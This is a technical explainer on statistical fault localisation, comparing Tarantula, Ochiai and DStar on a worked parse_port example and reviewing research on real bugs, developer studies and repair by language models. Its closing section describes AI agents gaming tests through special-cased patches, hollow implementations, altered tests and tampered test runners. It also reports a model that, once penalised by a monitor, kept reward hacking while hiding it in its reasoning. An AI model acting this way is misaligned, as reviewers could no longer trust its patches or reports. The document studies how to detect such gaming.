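| 5 `if n <= 0 or n > 65535:` | – | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| 6 `raise ValueError(s)` | – | – | ran | ran | ran |
| 7 `return n` | – | ran | – | – | – |
| Result | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Each line's score depends on four counts. Let f be the number of failing tests that run the line and p the number of passing tests that run it. F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. The three best-known formulas are

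Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

DStar = f² / (p + (F − f))

All three are based on the idea that faulty code normally has to run before it can make a test fail. A line becomes more suspicious when failing tests run it and less suspicious when passing tests do.

*How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (Smytzek and Zeller, 2026) traces the history of the formulas. Jones and colleagues introduced Tarantula in 2002 to colour source code by suspiciousness. It compares the share of failing tests that run a line with the share of passing tests that do. Abreu and colleagues borrowed Ochiai from molecular biology in 2006. It measures how closely the list of tests that ran a line matches the list of tests that failed, and reaches 1 only when the lists are identical. An early comparison found Ochiai more effective than Tarantula, according to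 the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016).

DStar, which Wong and colleagues proposed in 2012, scores a line by raising the number of failing tests that ran it to a power, then dividing by the number of passing tests that ran it plus the number of failing tests that did not. The star stands for the exponent, which *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) sets to 2, as earlier studies recommend.

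These are the scores for Patch A, with the most suspicious line first:

| Line | f | p | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.447 | 0.250 |
| 3 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the Ochiai score for line 6 is 1/√(1 × (1 + 2)), or 0.577. The raise statement ranks first, although its code is correct, and the faulty condition on line 5 ties with line 4 for second.

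All three formulas produce the same order, as they always do when only one test fails. Every line that the failing test runs then has f = F = 1, so its score depends only on how many passing tests run it. The formulas can disagree when several tests fail. Suppose two tests fail and four pass. One failing test runs line X, and no passing test does. Both failing tests and one passing test run line Y. Tarantula ranks X higher (1 against 0.8) because it gives the maximum score to any line that only failing tests run. Ochiai ranks Y higher (0.82 against 0.71), as does DStar (4 against 1), because both failing tests run Y.

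### What a score means

A suspiciousness score measures how closely running a line correlates with test failure in one particular test suite. It doesn't behave like the probability that a piece of code is faulty, although *Leveraging Stack Traces for Spectrum-based Fault Localization in the Absence of Failing Tests* (Pacheco, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it that way. DStar scores can exceed 1, and the Ochiai scores for Patch A add up to about 2.5 even though only one line is faulty. Three more passing tests with ports that are too large would lower line 6's score from 0.577 to 0.408, with no change to the code.

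The score also doesn't show whether a patch is correct. Suppose Patch C, which is correct, faces the same five tests, except that one wrongly expects "-1" to return −1. That test fails, and line 6 now gets an Ochiai score of 0.707, higher than any line in Patch A. SBFL doesn't check whether the tests themselves are right, so a wrong test can give lines in a correct patch high scores. If no test fails, every line scores zero.

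### Why the faulty line comes second

The failure becomes visible at the raise statement on line 6, but line 5 determines whether that statement runs. Adding more tests wouldn't rank line 5 above line 6. Every run that reaches line 6 has already executed line 5, so line 6 can never have more passing runs than line 5, and every failing run that Patch A's mistake causes executes both lines. Line 5 could at best tie with line 6, and only if the "8080" test were removed, because it is the only test that runs line 5 and then continues to line 7.

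SBFL does better when the fault is inside a branch that few tests enter. Smytzek and Zeller give the example of a function that finds the middle of three numbers but has a wrong assignment in one branch. The failing test and only one of the five passing tests run that line. Tarantula gives it a score of 0.833, and the next-highest score is 0.714.

Line 5 has the opposite problem, because three passing tests run it and each lowers its score. *Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Study on the Impact of Coincidental Correct Test Cases*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, examines the effect of such runs, which execute a fault but still pass. Leaving them out would help, but a tool would have to identify them before the fault has been located.

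Lines 4 and 5 tie because the same tests run both. A test with the input "abc" would separate them, because line 4 would raise an error before line 5 ran. Only an input that isn't text would separate lines 1 and 2. Ties like these can cover much of a function. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) tried to locate the faults in 488 wrong solutions to programming tasks, written by language models. Even with a much larger test suite than a developer would have, Jha could use the ranking for only 177 of them. For most of the others, the lines tied for first place covered more than 60 per cent of the function.

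#### Several faults

A second fault can push the first one down the list. Suppose Patch A also changed line 3 to return 8 instead of 80, so that the tests for "" and "0" both fail. The Ochiai scores become:

| Line | f | p | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (faulty) | 1 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.632 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.408 |
| 5 (faulty) and 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.354 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lines 1 and 2 now rank above line 5 because they ran in both failing tests, although they caused neither failure. Correcting line 3 and rerunning the tests would restore the original scores.

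*Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) automates something similar. Its tool, FLITSR, repeatedly selects smaller sets of tests that better isolate one fault, and raises the ranking of faults that other code had masked. The researchers tested it on 75,000 program variants with up to 32 planted faults, and on 326 versions of real programs with up to 14 real faults. Compared with the best ordinary formula, FLITSR reduced the amount of code a developer would have to inspect in vain by 30 to 90 per cent.

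#### Missing code

The original parse_port lacks a check for negative numbers, so it fails the "-1" test. Line 7, `return n`, has the highest Ochiai score, 0.707. The line is correct, but its score is a useful hint because a check inserted just before it would fix the bug.

Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, report that 30 per cent of the fixes in the Defects4J collection of Java bugs add missing code instead of changing existing code. A ranking can't include a line that doesn't exist, so the researchers worked out by hand where a developer could have inserted each missing piece, and counted the ranking as successful if it reached any of those places. In one bug, a missing condition could have gone in three places. This is a sensible way to score a tool, but a developer who reaches the right place still has to realise that code is missing.

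### The search for a best formula

Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas, and for years compared them mainly by experiment. In 2013, Xiaoyuan Xie and colleagues published a way to compare them by proof, for programs with a single fault. Formula A is at least as good as formula B if, for every program and test suite, every line that A ranks above the fault is also above it under B, and every line that B ranks below the fault is also below it under A. A formula is maximal if no other formula is strictly better in this sense.

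Yoo, Xie and colleagues then proved in *Human Competitiveness of Genetic Programming in Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation* (2017) that no formula can be at least as good as all others on every program and fault, provided that ties are broken consistently. They also studied formulas that a computer evolved by repeatedly altering and selecting candidates, and found that some were maximal. A summary by their research group COINSE, *Human competitiveness of GP* (2017), describes the result as an expanding set of maximal formulas, each better than others for some faults and possibly worse for other faults. *Performance Analysis of Maximal Risk Evaluation Formulas for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2020) counts nine maximal formulas among sixty, in five groups.

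These proofs say less about real programs than they seem to, because real bugs often don't fit the single-fault assumption. Op2, a formula from 2011 that is optimal under such assumptions, is

Op2 = f − p / (P + 1)

The fraction is always below 1, so Op2 sorts lines by the number of failing tests that ran them and uses the passing tests only to break ties. This ranking is ideal if one faulty line causes every failure. But in the two-fault version of Patch A, Op2 ranks lines 1 and 2 first, above both faulty lines.

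### Accuracy on real bugs

Until 2017, most experiments used artificial faults, which researchers or tools had planted in working programs. Pearson and colleagues tested whether the results held for real bugs. They compared seven techniques on 310 real bugs from Defects4J and 2,995 artificial ones, which they created by making small changes to the lines that developers had fixed.

The EXAM score is the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements in the program, so lower scores are better. Tied statements share their average rank. In Patch A, line 5 ties for second and third place among seven lines, which gives it a rank of 2.5 and an EXAM score of 2.5/7, or 0.36. In a program with 10,000 statements, a score of 0.04 means that a developer working down the list would reach the fault at the 400th statement.

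Average scores for five of the techniques were:

| Technique | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Op2 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| DStar | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |

Metallaxis makes small changes to each statement and checks whether they affect the failing tests, so it isn't an SBFL formula. It came first on artificial faults and second to last on real ones. One reason is that artificial faults are made with the same kind of small change, such as turning a plus into a minus, so Metallaxis often tries the exact repair, whereas almost no real bug can be fixed so simply.

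Pearson and colleagues also checked ten claims from earlier papers that one technique beats another. They confirmed seven on artificial faults, though mostly with very small differences, and none on real faults. For example, Ochiai and Tarantula did equally well on 232 of the 310 real bugs. Some of these equal results may come from bugs with a single failing test, for which the two formulas always rank code identically.

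Scores depended far more on how easy the bug was to locate than on the choice of formula, which explained at most 2 per cent of the variation not due to the bugs themselves. On a larger set of 395 real bugs, DStar ranked at least one faulty statement in the top five for 30 per cent and in the top ten for 39 per cent. Most real fixes change several statements, however, and DStar ranked all the faulty statements in the top ten for only 23 per cent of the bugs.

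Even these figures may be optimistic, because the tests in Defects4J come from developers, who may know the fault when they write them. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that the techniques score better with such tests than with tests provided by users.

#### Python bugs and richer data

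Smytzek and Zeller's study, from November 2026, covers 310 real bugs in 20 Python projects. Tarantula, the oldest formula, did slightly better than Ochiai on most measures. For 16.7 per cent of the bugs, the line it ranked first was one the developers had changed, and for 52.3 per cent such a line was in its top ten. DStar's figures were 11.0 and 33.2 per cent.

DStar's poor result probably has more to do with how it was implemented than with the formula. If every failing test and no passing test runs a line, DStar divides by zero. Such a line should be the most suspicious, but a program that replaces the undefined result with zero puts it at the bottom of the ranking. This would fit the study's finding that DStar gave a score of exactly zero to 35.2 per cent of the lines the developers had changed, compared with 20.8 per cent overall. The formula itself, like Tarantula and Ochiai, gives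 zero only to lines that no failing test runs.

Smytzek and Zeller mainly set out to test whether more detailed recordings improve the ranking. They recorded variable values, condition outcomes and similar features of each run. For each bug, they trained a model to tell failing runs from passing ones, then raised the scores of lines whose features helped the model do this. Averaged over five formulas, the share of bugs with a changed line ranked first rose only from 15.3 to 16.1 per cent. Random weights did slightly better, at 17.3 per cent.

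The cause appears to be a shortage of failing tests. For 72 per cent of the bugs, only one test failed, and a single failing run differs from the passing runs in many ways unrelated to where the fix belongs. In Patch A, three facts each separate the run on "0" from all the passing runs: n equals 0, s is "0", and the run raises an error for a valid port.

Learning from other bugs helped much more. Smytzek and Zeller trained a second model on bugs from the other 19 projects to learn what sort of evidence tends to accompany a fault. The model used the SBFL scores, the recorded features and the order of events in each run. The share of bugs with a changed line ranked first rose to 29.0 per cent, and the average EXAM score fell from 0.237 to 0.080. With random values in place of the features, the figures were 18.7 per cent and 0.130, so the features account for most of the gain in first places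 but less than half of the gain in EXAM score. Smytzek and Zeller designed this second experiment after seeing the first one fail, so it needs repeating.

### Whether a ranked list helps

These measurements assume that a developer reads down the list and recognises the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), watched people use such a list and found that they mostly didn't read down it or recognise the fault when they reached it.

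In their main experiment, 24 graduate students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One was in a version of Tetris, where square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them, and the other was in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files. Half the students had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula for the Tetris bug, and the other half had one for the NanoXML bug. Each half used an ordinary debugger for the other bug.

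Students with the list finished slightly sooner on both tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The benefit was clear only among the ten strongest students, and only for Tetris, which took them an average of 8 minutes 51 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 28 seconds without it.

Parnin and Orso tested ten more students and secretly changed the rankings for half of them. They moved the faulty Tetris statement from 7th to 35th place and the faulty NanoXML statement from 83rd to 16th. Neither change made a significant difference, although groups of five are too small to rule out an effect. Four of the five students with the worse Tetris ranking still found the fault through a higher-ranked statement in the same function.

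The students also jumped around the list, looking for statements that fitted their own idea of the cause. Ten of them clicked on the faulty statement, but nine of those kept using the list, for another ten minutes on average. For Patch A, by contrast, ranking the wrong line first would do little harm, because a developer sent to line 6 would see the condition directly above it.

Several students without the list patched the bug superficially, changing the code that rotates the blocks so that the problem no longer appeared but leaving the actual mistake in place. None of the students who used the list to fix the bug did this.

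#### Replies with professionals

The study won an award for its influence ten years later (ISSTA, *Automated Debugging*, 2021), but it covered only two bugs and no professional developers. In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016), Xia, Bao and colleagues studied the same question with 36 professionals and 16 real bugs from Defects4J. Each person tried to fix four bugs, given the failing and passing tests but no description of the problem.

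| | Faulty statements in places 1–5 | Faulty statements in places 6–10 | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average time per fixed bug | 11.4 min | 16.4 min | 26.5 min |

The benefit is large, and rank clearly mattered here. Three quarters of the participants with a list checked the top five statements in order, but only a third went on to the sixth. Xia and colleagues suggest that Parnin and Orso saw no effect because 83rd and 16th place are both too low for anyone to bother checking.

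However, Xia and colleagues made these lists without an SBFL formula. They shuffled statements from the runs and placed the faulty ones in the top five or just below. The experiment therefore measures how useful a good ranking is. DStar produced a ranking that good for well under half of the bugs in Pearson and colleagues' study, and a developer can't tell in advance whether a particular list is good.

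Xia and colleagues also describe a less favourable study in which third-year students used Ochiai rankings on 17 tasks. Its researchers concluded that the tool could slightly weaken programmers' ability to detect faults. The programs had at most 500 lines, so the students may not have needed help locating the faulty code.

In *Enlightened Debugging*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried to replace the fixed list with a tool called Enlighten, which starts from SBFL scores and prompts the developer for feedback as it narrows the search.

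#### Rankings for language models

When an AI agent repairs its own patch, a language model uses the ranking. Jha tested whether a ranking helps a language model repair code, using the 177 wrong solutions with usable scores. Three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters made 16 attempts at each repair in three ways. They replaced only the most suspicious lines, replaced a random stretch of code of the same length, or wrote a new solution without seeing the old one.

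Starting again worked best, with about 10 per cent of the new solutions correct, compared with 4 per cent of repairs to suspicious lines and 1 per cent of repairs to random lines. In almost half of the attempts to replace suspicious lines, the model wrote the same code again. The higher success rate for suspicious lines than for random ones suggests that the scores pointed to the right area, but the difference wasn't significant for any one model.

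Each repair to suspicious lines used about 22 tokens (word fragments), against 371 for a new solution, but 16 such repairs together solved fewer tasks than a single fresh attempt. The tasks were small and self-contained, which favours starting again. An agent can't rewrite a project with hundreds of thousands of lines, so it has more use there for a hint about where to look.

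## Fault localisation when every test passes

An agent usually submits a patch only after the visible tests pass. If a reviewer reruns them, no run fails, so SBFL has nothing to compare the passing runs with. The original parse_port failed the "-1" test, and a ranking based on that failure could help the agent find the original bug. Once the patch makes the test pass, the test no longer provides that information, even if the patch contains a new fault.

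This table counts how many of the four original tests run each line. All four tests pass on all three patches.

| Line | Patches A and C | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3a | – | 3 |
| 3b | – | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

Since no test fails, f and F in the Ochiai formula are both zero. The score for line 5 of Patch A is 0/√(0 × (0 + 3)), or zero divided by zero, which tools normally replace with zero. Every other line gets the same result. Tarantula also divides zero by zero, and DStar gives zero.

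No formula that uses only the counts and test results can distinguish the faulty Patch A from the correct Patch C, because these are the same for both patches. Ranking lines by how few passing tests run them would find thinly tested code, which may be correct. In Patch B, it would put the special case on line 3b joint first with three correct lines, 3, 6 and 7.

### How often the visible tests fail

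Even before an agent submits anything, its faulty drafts often pass the tests it can see. Jha studied 488 wrong solutions from three models, which each wrote one solution per task for three programming benchmarks. Of these solutions, 212 passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. Another 44 (9.0 per cent) failed a public test and gave a usable fault-localisation ranking. The remaining 232 gave no usable ranking for other reasons, such as a tie across most of the function.

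Adding up to 80 tests per task raised the number of usable rankings from 44 to 177. Of the newly ranked solutions, 62 had passed all the public tests. Very few wrong solutions passed the larger suite, and ties between lines became the main obstacle. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 2,880 simulated programs, where the number of lines tied with the faulty one was the best predictor of whether SBFL could find it.

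Jha concludes that the strength of the tests limits this kind of repair more than the quality of the ranking does. The tasks were single functions or classes, so the 9 per cent may not apply to a project with thousands of tests. That figure is also for first drafts. When agents submit patches because all the visible tests pass, none of those patches has a usable ranking from those tests, by definition.

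Running tests the agent skipped can help, but half of the patches that Wang and colleagues judged to be certainly incorrect had passed the project's full test suite.

### Using a crash in place of a failing test

Users sometimes find a fault that the tests miss. If the program crashes, they can send a stack trace, which lists the functions that were active at that moment and the line each had reached.

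Pacheco and colleagues studied 60 such crash reports from Defects4J. They used the version of each program from just before the report, to exclude tests that developers had added after learning about the bug. A test failed because of the reported bug in only two of the 60 cases (3.33 per cent). Among bugs reported without a stack trace, a test failed because of the bug in 16 of 157 cases.

In another 35 of the 60 cases, some tests failed, but for unrelated reasons. This can be worse than having no failures, because Ochiai produces a normal-looking ranking for the wrong problem. It put a faulty method in the top five for only two of the bugs.

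SBEST, a tool built by Pacheco and colleagues, uses the stack trace to choose substitutes for the missing failing tests. It takes the first five entries in the trace that belong to the program itself and finds the 15 tests that run the most lines of those methods. It labels these tests as failing, whatever their real results, and all the others as passing. It then calculates Ochiai scores from the new labels and adds a bonus for each method's place in the stack trace (1 for the top entry, 1/2 for the next, and so on).

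| Ranking | Faulty method first | Faulty method in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai with the real test results | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Ochiai with the new labels | 4 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Stack trace, read from the top | 16 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| SBEST | 17 of 60 | 33 of 60 |

The new labels are better than the real test results but much worse than reading down the stack trace, which listed a faulty method in two thirds of the cases. SBEST's clearest gain over the stack trace was 32 per cent in mean average precision, which considers every faulty method instead of only the highest-ranked one. Even this gain may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the number 15 by trying several values, apparently on the same bugs.

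A stack trace would be very useful for Patch A. If the program passes "0" to parse_port and nothing handles the resulting ValueError, the trace shows line 6 and the code that made the call. It would be less useful for Patch B. Given "-2", parse_port returns −2 without an error, and the program crashes later, when other code tries to open that port. By then parse_port has returned, so it doesn't appear in the stack trace. In either case, there is no stack trace to examine until someone runs the faulty program and it crashes.

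### Using monitors and divergences

SBFL needs a label for each run, but the label doesn't have to come from a test. It could come from a runtime monitor, for example. The port monitor described earlier reports nothing on the four original tests, but it reports a violation if a reviewer also runs Patch B on "-2". Treating that run as a failure gives these scores:

| Line in Patch B | f | p | Ochiai |
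|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.577 |
| 3a | 1 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.447 |
| 3, 3b and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is a reasonable result, because line 7 returns the bad value. But the formula gives zero to line 3b, which raises the error for "-1" alone, because that line runs only when the special case works.

A tool can also label a run as a failure when it diverges from the old program, but this flags the changes that the user requested too. Suppose the tool does this for the four tests and the input "0". Patch C diverges only on "-1", as it should, yet its line 6 scores 0.707. The same line scores 0.816 in Patch A, which also diverges on "0". Both patches look suspicious, and a reviewer can't tell from the difference in scores which one is wrong.

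The ranking becomes useful if the tool labels only unwanted divergences as failures. For Patch A, the run on "0" would then be the only failure, and the scores would be the same as with the fifth test in the previous section. But someone must first decide that the change is unwanted, and by then there may be little left to locate. If the program is deterministic, a divergence between the two versions must come from the edits, and Patch A edits only one line. SBFL would save more work on a patch with hundreds of edits.

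### Constraints written by a language model

A rule can also describe intermediate values in a calculation, where a fault may be visible before it affects the result. In *SEMLOC*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models write such rules, called constraints. Their tool, SemLoc, uses constraints instead of line coverage. It records which constraints each test violates and calculates an Ochiai score for each constraint.

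The main example is softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It uses exponentials, which become too large for the computer to represent when the inputs are large. The usual fix is to subtract the largest input from every input first, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The faulty version adds the largest input instead, so it passes two tests with small inputs but fails two with large ones. All four tests run the same lines, so SBFL gives every line they run the same score.

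The model proposes four constraints:

| Constraint | Passing tests that violate it | Failing tests that violate it | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input list is not empty | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| The program finds the largest input correctly | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| No shifted value is positive | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.71 |
| Every result is between 0 and 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The constraint with the highest score only confirms that the output is wrong. The one about shifted values describes the mistake, but its score is lower because the passing tests violate it too. SemLoc therefore gives less weight to constraints on the function's output and then tests possible repairs. The model rewrites a suspicious line to satisfy a constraint, and SemLoc reruns the tests. Changing the return line doesn't help, but replacing the plus with a minus makes all four tests pass, so SemLoc ranks the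 line with the plus first and marks it as verified.

#### What the constraints add

Yang and colleagues tested SemLoc with four models on 809 real bugs from 750 GitHub projects. This table shows how often each method ranked the faulty line first, averaged over the models where a method uses one:

| Method | Faulty line first |
|---|---|
| Ochiai | 15.7% |
| Model given only the function | 50.0% |
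| SemLoc | 81.4% |
| Model given the same information as SemLoc | 82.0% |

The last two figures don't differ significantly for any of the models, so a model that sees the function, the tests and the error messages locates the fault about as well when it simply names a line.

SemLoc shows which answers a test run supports. It verified 68.4 per cent of its first answers, and 93.6 per cent of those were correct. The models' own confidence was a weaker guide. They reported at least 90 per cent confidence in 76.2 per cent of their answers, and 84.1 per cent of those were correct. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, confidence worked about as well as verification, so SemLoc's advantage may shrink as models improve.

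"Correct" here describes only the line. A verified repair is plausible in the sense used earlier, because it has passed the tests. For about a fifth of the correct lines that SemLoc verified, the repair differed from the developers' fix, though some of these repairs may be equivalent to it.

The comparison puts Ochiai at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose bugs inside expressions, such as a wrong operator, where coverage reveals little. They also left out bugs where a failing test crashed on the faulty line. However, SBFL had plenty of failing tests to work with, because an AI agent wrote new tests for each function after seeing the correct version, and an average of 5.1 of them failed on the faulty one. Someone reviewing an agent's patch has neither the correct version nor those failing tests.

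#### Constraints without failing tests

SemLoc needs failing tests to check its answers. It accepts a repair if every failing test now passes and no passing test breaks. If there are no failing tests, any edit that breaks no test meets this condition, so the check no longer shows which line was at fault.

Without the check, a developer would have to rely on the constraints themselves, and many of them are wrong. When Yang and colleagues compared the constraints with the corrected programs, 51.9 per cent of those that failing tests had violated also failed on the corrected version or were otherwise false for it.

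One of these came from a function that should halve a number and round down, but doesn't round. A correct constraint required the rounded value, and nine failing tests violated it. Another constraint required the result to differ from the unrounded value, and 17 failing tests violated it. This second constraint is wrong because even numbers need no rounding. A developer judging by the violations alone would trust the wrong constraint more. SemLoc still found the right repair because it used the constraint only to choose a line and used the tests to check the repair.

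A good constraint can expose a fault even when every test passes. In the softmax example, both passing tests produce positive shifted values, so a developer who knew these values should never be positive could find the mistake. But passing tests violated at least one constraint in 61.2 per cent of the experiment's runs, and a violation alone doesn't show whether the code or the constraint is wrong.

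Constraints inferred from passing runs locate faults much less accurately than the models' constraints. Yang and colleagues put Daikon's rules through the same process, without the model's own guesses or the repair step. Daikon's 78 rules per program ranked the faulty line first for 3.8 per cent of the bugs, while the models' 3.4 constraints per program did so for 32.2 per cent. The models were given the failing tests and could infer the code's purpose, whereas Daikon could only generalise from what the program had done.

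The most relevant figure for a patch that passes its tests may be the 50 per cent for models given only the function, without test results. These models still did far better than Ochiai. But all 809 functions contained a bug, so the figure doesn't show how often the models would flag a line in correct code.

### Where the knowledge comes from

SBFL counts which lines run in the runs labelled as failures. Everything it "knows" about what the program should do is in those labels. The run of Patch A on "0" makes this clear. The program executes the same lines each time, but the scores depend on who judges the result:

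| Source of the label | Verdict on the run | Line 5 | Line 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who wants "0" to return 0 | fail | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| A model that thinks zero is negative | pass | 0 | 0 |
| The monitor for returned port numbers | pass | 0 | 0 |

The mistaken model would also label Patch C's run on "0" as a failure. Line 7, which correctly returns 0, would then score 0.707, the highest in the correct patch. If the agent that wrote Patch A also supplies the labels, its misunderstanding of the issue can hide the fault in Patch A and make correct code in Patch C look faulty.

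Someone reviewing a patch should therefore settle whether a particular behaviour is wrong before asking SBFL where it comes from.

### Rankings in repair tools

Agents can use a ranking more easily while they are still working on a patch and at least one test fails. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2025) added the lines with Ochiai scores above 0.5 to the model's prompt, along with the test results. The method was tested on 3,902 faulty programs from programming contests, with a single query and with repeated attempts in which the model could see its earlier patches.

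| Model | One query, tests only | One query, tests and ranking | Repeated, tests only | Repeated, tests and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.8% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.2% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.9% | 30.2% | 38.4% | 38.8% |

The ranking helped every time, but usually by only two to four percentage points, and these models are now old. Farzandway and Ghassemi didn't try marking random lines, so the gain may not come entirely from the scores. They also counted a program as repaired if it passed all its tests, including those whose results were in the prompt.

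Jha's experiment, described in the previous section, did include random lines. Besides measuring success rates per attempt, Jha counted the faulty solutions that one method repaired within 16 attempts and another didn't. In 3 cases, replacing the most suspicious lines worked and generating a fresh solution didn't, while in 40 the reverse was true. The difference was even clearer for a fourth model, which Jha tested separately, at 0 to 25. Of the original three models, only Gemma 4 showed no significant difference.

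Replacing suspicious lines did better than replacing random lines in 11 cases and worse in 1. The difference was statistically significant only when Jha combined the results from the three models, which the analysis plan had not treated as the main test.

These results are stronger evidence about repair than about diagnosis. A ranking may identify the right line even if the model then fails to fix it, and the models often just reproduced the old code. Jha also tried letting the model replace about five lines instead of one. It then reproduced the old code less than 5 per cent of the time but still did worse than with a fresh attempt, so repetition doesn't fully explain the loss. The random-line comparison is better evidence about diagnosis and weakly favours the ranking, but the experiment measured only successful repairs and didn't check whether the marked lines contained the fault.

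Except for the fourth model's result, these figures come from the 177 solutions for which the larger test suite gave a usable ranking. On the 44 where the public tests alone gave one, the suspicious lines did better than fresh attempts in 2 cases and worse in 10, and better than random lines in 7 cases and worse in 1. Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clear results therefore depend on tests that a repair tool wouldn't normally have.

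Jha cites an experiment on whole projects by Al Awad and Ivanov, in which models repaired 44.7 per cent of issues without a hint, about 49 per cent when a tool predicted which files to change, and 52.4 per cent when given the correct files. Al Awad and Ivanov didn't test how much of this gain would have come from a second attempt without hints.

### Ranking the steps of agents

Researchers have also applied SBFL to the logs of several agents working together, treating the agents' steps like lines of code. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, reran each failed task 20 times and used a language model to group equivalent steps, so they could count how often each occurred in failed and successful runs. Their method identified the step responsible for 29.35 per cent of 184 failures and the responsible agent for 57.61 per cent, but took about 105 minutes per failure.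 When a language model read the log instead, the best approach identified the step in 19.68 per cent of cases, even with access to the correct answer to the task. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, applied a simpler version to five SWE-bench Verified tasks and picked the most responsible agent in three of them, though the same language model that ran the agents also judged which agent was most responsible. Both methods depend on knowing which runs failed, so they can't find the cause of a faulty patch if every rerun also passes the visible tests.

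## Patches written to satisfy the tests

Patch B raises an error for "-1", the only negative port in the tests, but still accepts every other negative port. This looks like test gaming, which means making the tests pass without doing the work they are meant to check. Researchers who train AI models often call it reward hacking, a broader term for scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, list 54 kinds of gaming in code. For someone reviewing a patch, four observable forms cover most of them:

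| Form | What the patch does | Example for parse_port |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Recognises tested inputs and gives the expected results | Patch B |
| Hollow implementation | Supplies the functions that the tests call, without the work behind them | The issue also asks for a log of rejected ports, and the new logging function does nothing |
| Altered tests | Changes, skips or deletes a test or its expected result | The "-1" test now expects −1, so even the original program passes |
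| Interference with the test runner | Makes the test report unreliable | The report lists four passes, whatever parse_port returns |

These forms describe code and tests, not the agent's motives. An agent can also write a patch that is too narrow through honest overfitting, when it tries to solve the whole problem but draws the wrong conclusion from the visible tests. Many programs use −1 to mean "no value", so an agent might sincerely conclude that −1 is the only negative port anyone passes in and write Patch B. Another agent might write the same patch just to pass the test. The two patches would produce identical traces, because an execution trace shows what the code does and not why the agent wrote it.

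The agent's log of its own steps sometimes helps. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that tests of a finished patch can't show how the agent produced it. If an agent finds the developers' fix online and copies it, the patch is correct and the program runs normally, so only the agent's commands and network connections reveal the copying. An agent's written reasoning is less dependable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model when a monitor found gaming in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept gaming the tests but stopped revealing it.

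The motive hardly affects whether to merge Patch B, because the patch is wrong either way. It matters more when deciding how closely to check the same agent's other patches.

### Signs in a recording

Per-test coverage shows that only the "-1" test takes the branch on line 3b of Patch B. A branch that only one test takes is weak evidence of special-casing. For example, only the empty-string test takes the branch on line 3, but that branch is correct because an empty string needs its own rule.

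A better check is to change the input slightly and run the program again. Changing "-1" to "-2" changes Patch B's result from a ValueError to −2, while Patch C still raises the error. Changing "-1" to "0" also changes Patch C's result, but that change is correct. A changed result is suspicious only if the request requires the same behaviour for both inputs, so the tester has to know where the required behaviour changes.

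*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) reports a solution that calculated the right answer, although its code looked like blatant special-casing. The tests demanded an arbitrary format, so the program compared its result with a list of answers from the tests and printed each answer with a particular number of decimal places. A trace shows that this isn't special-casing, because the calculation runs before the comparison. In Patch B, the comparison comes first and the conversion to a number never runs.

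The usual sign of a hollow implementation is that expected work never happens. A test that checked only whether the logging function in the table raised an error would pass, but a system-call trace would show that the program never wrote to a file. Work can be missing for many innocent reasons, though. Patch D's cache returns a stored result without converting the text again, and a mock can stand in for a real server. An honest agent may also have left part of a feature unfinished.

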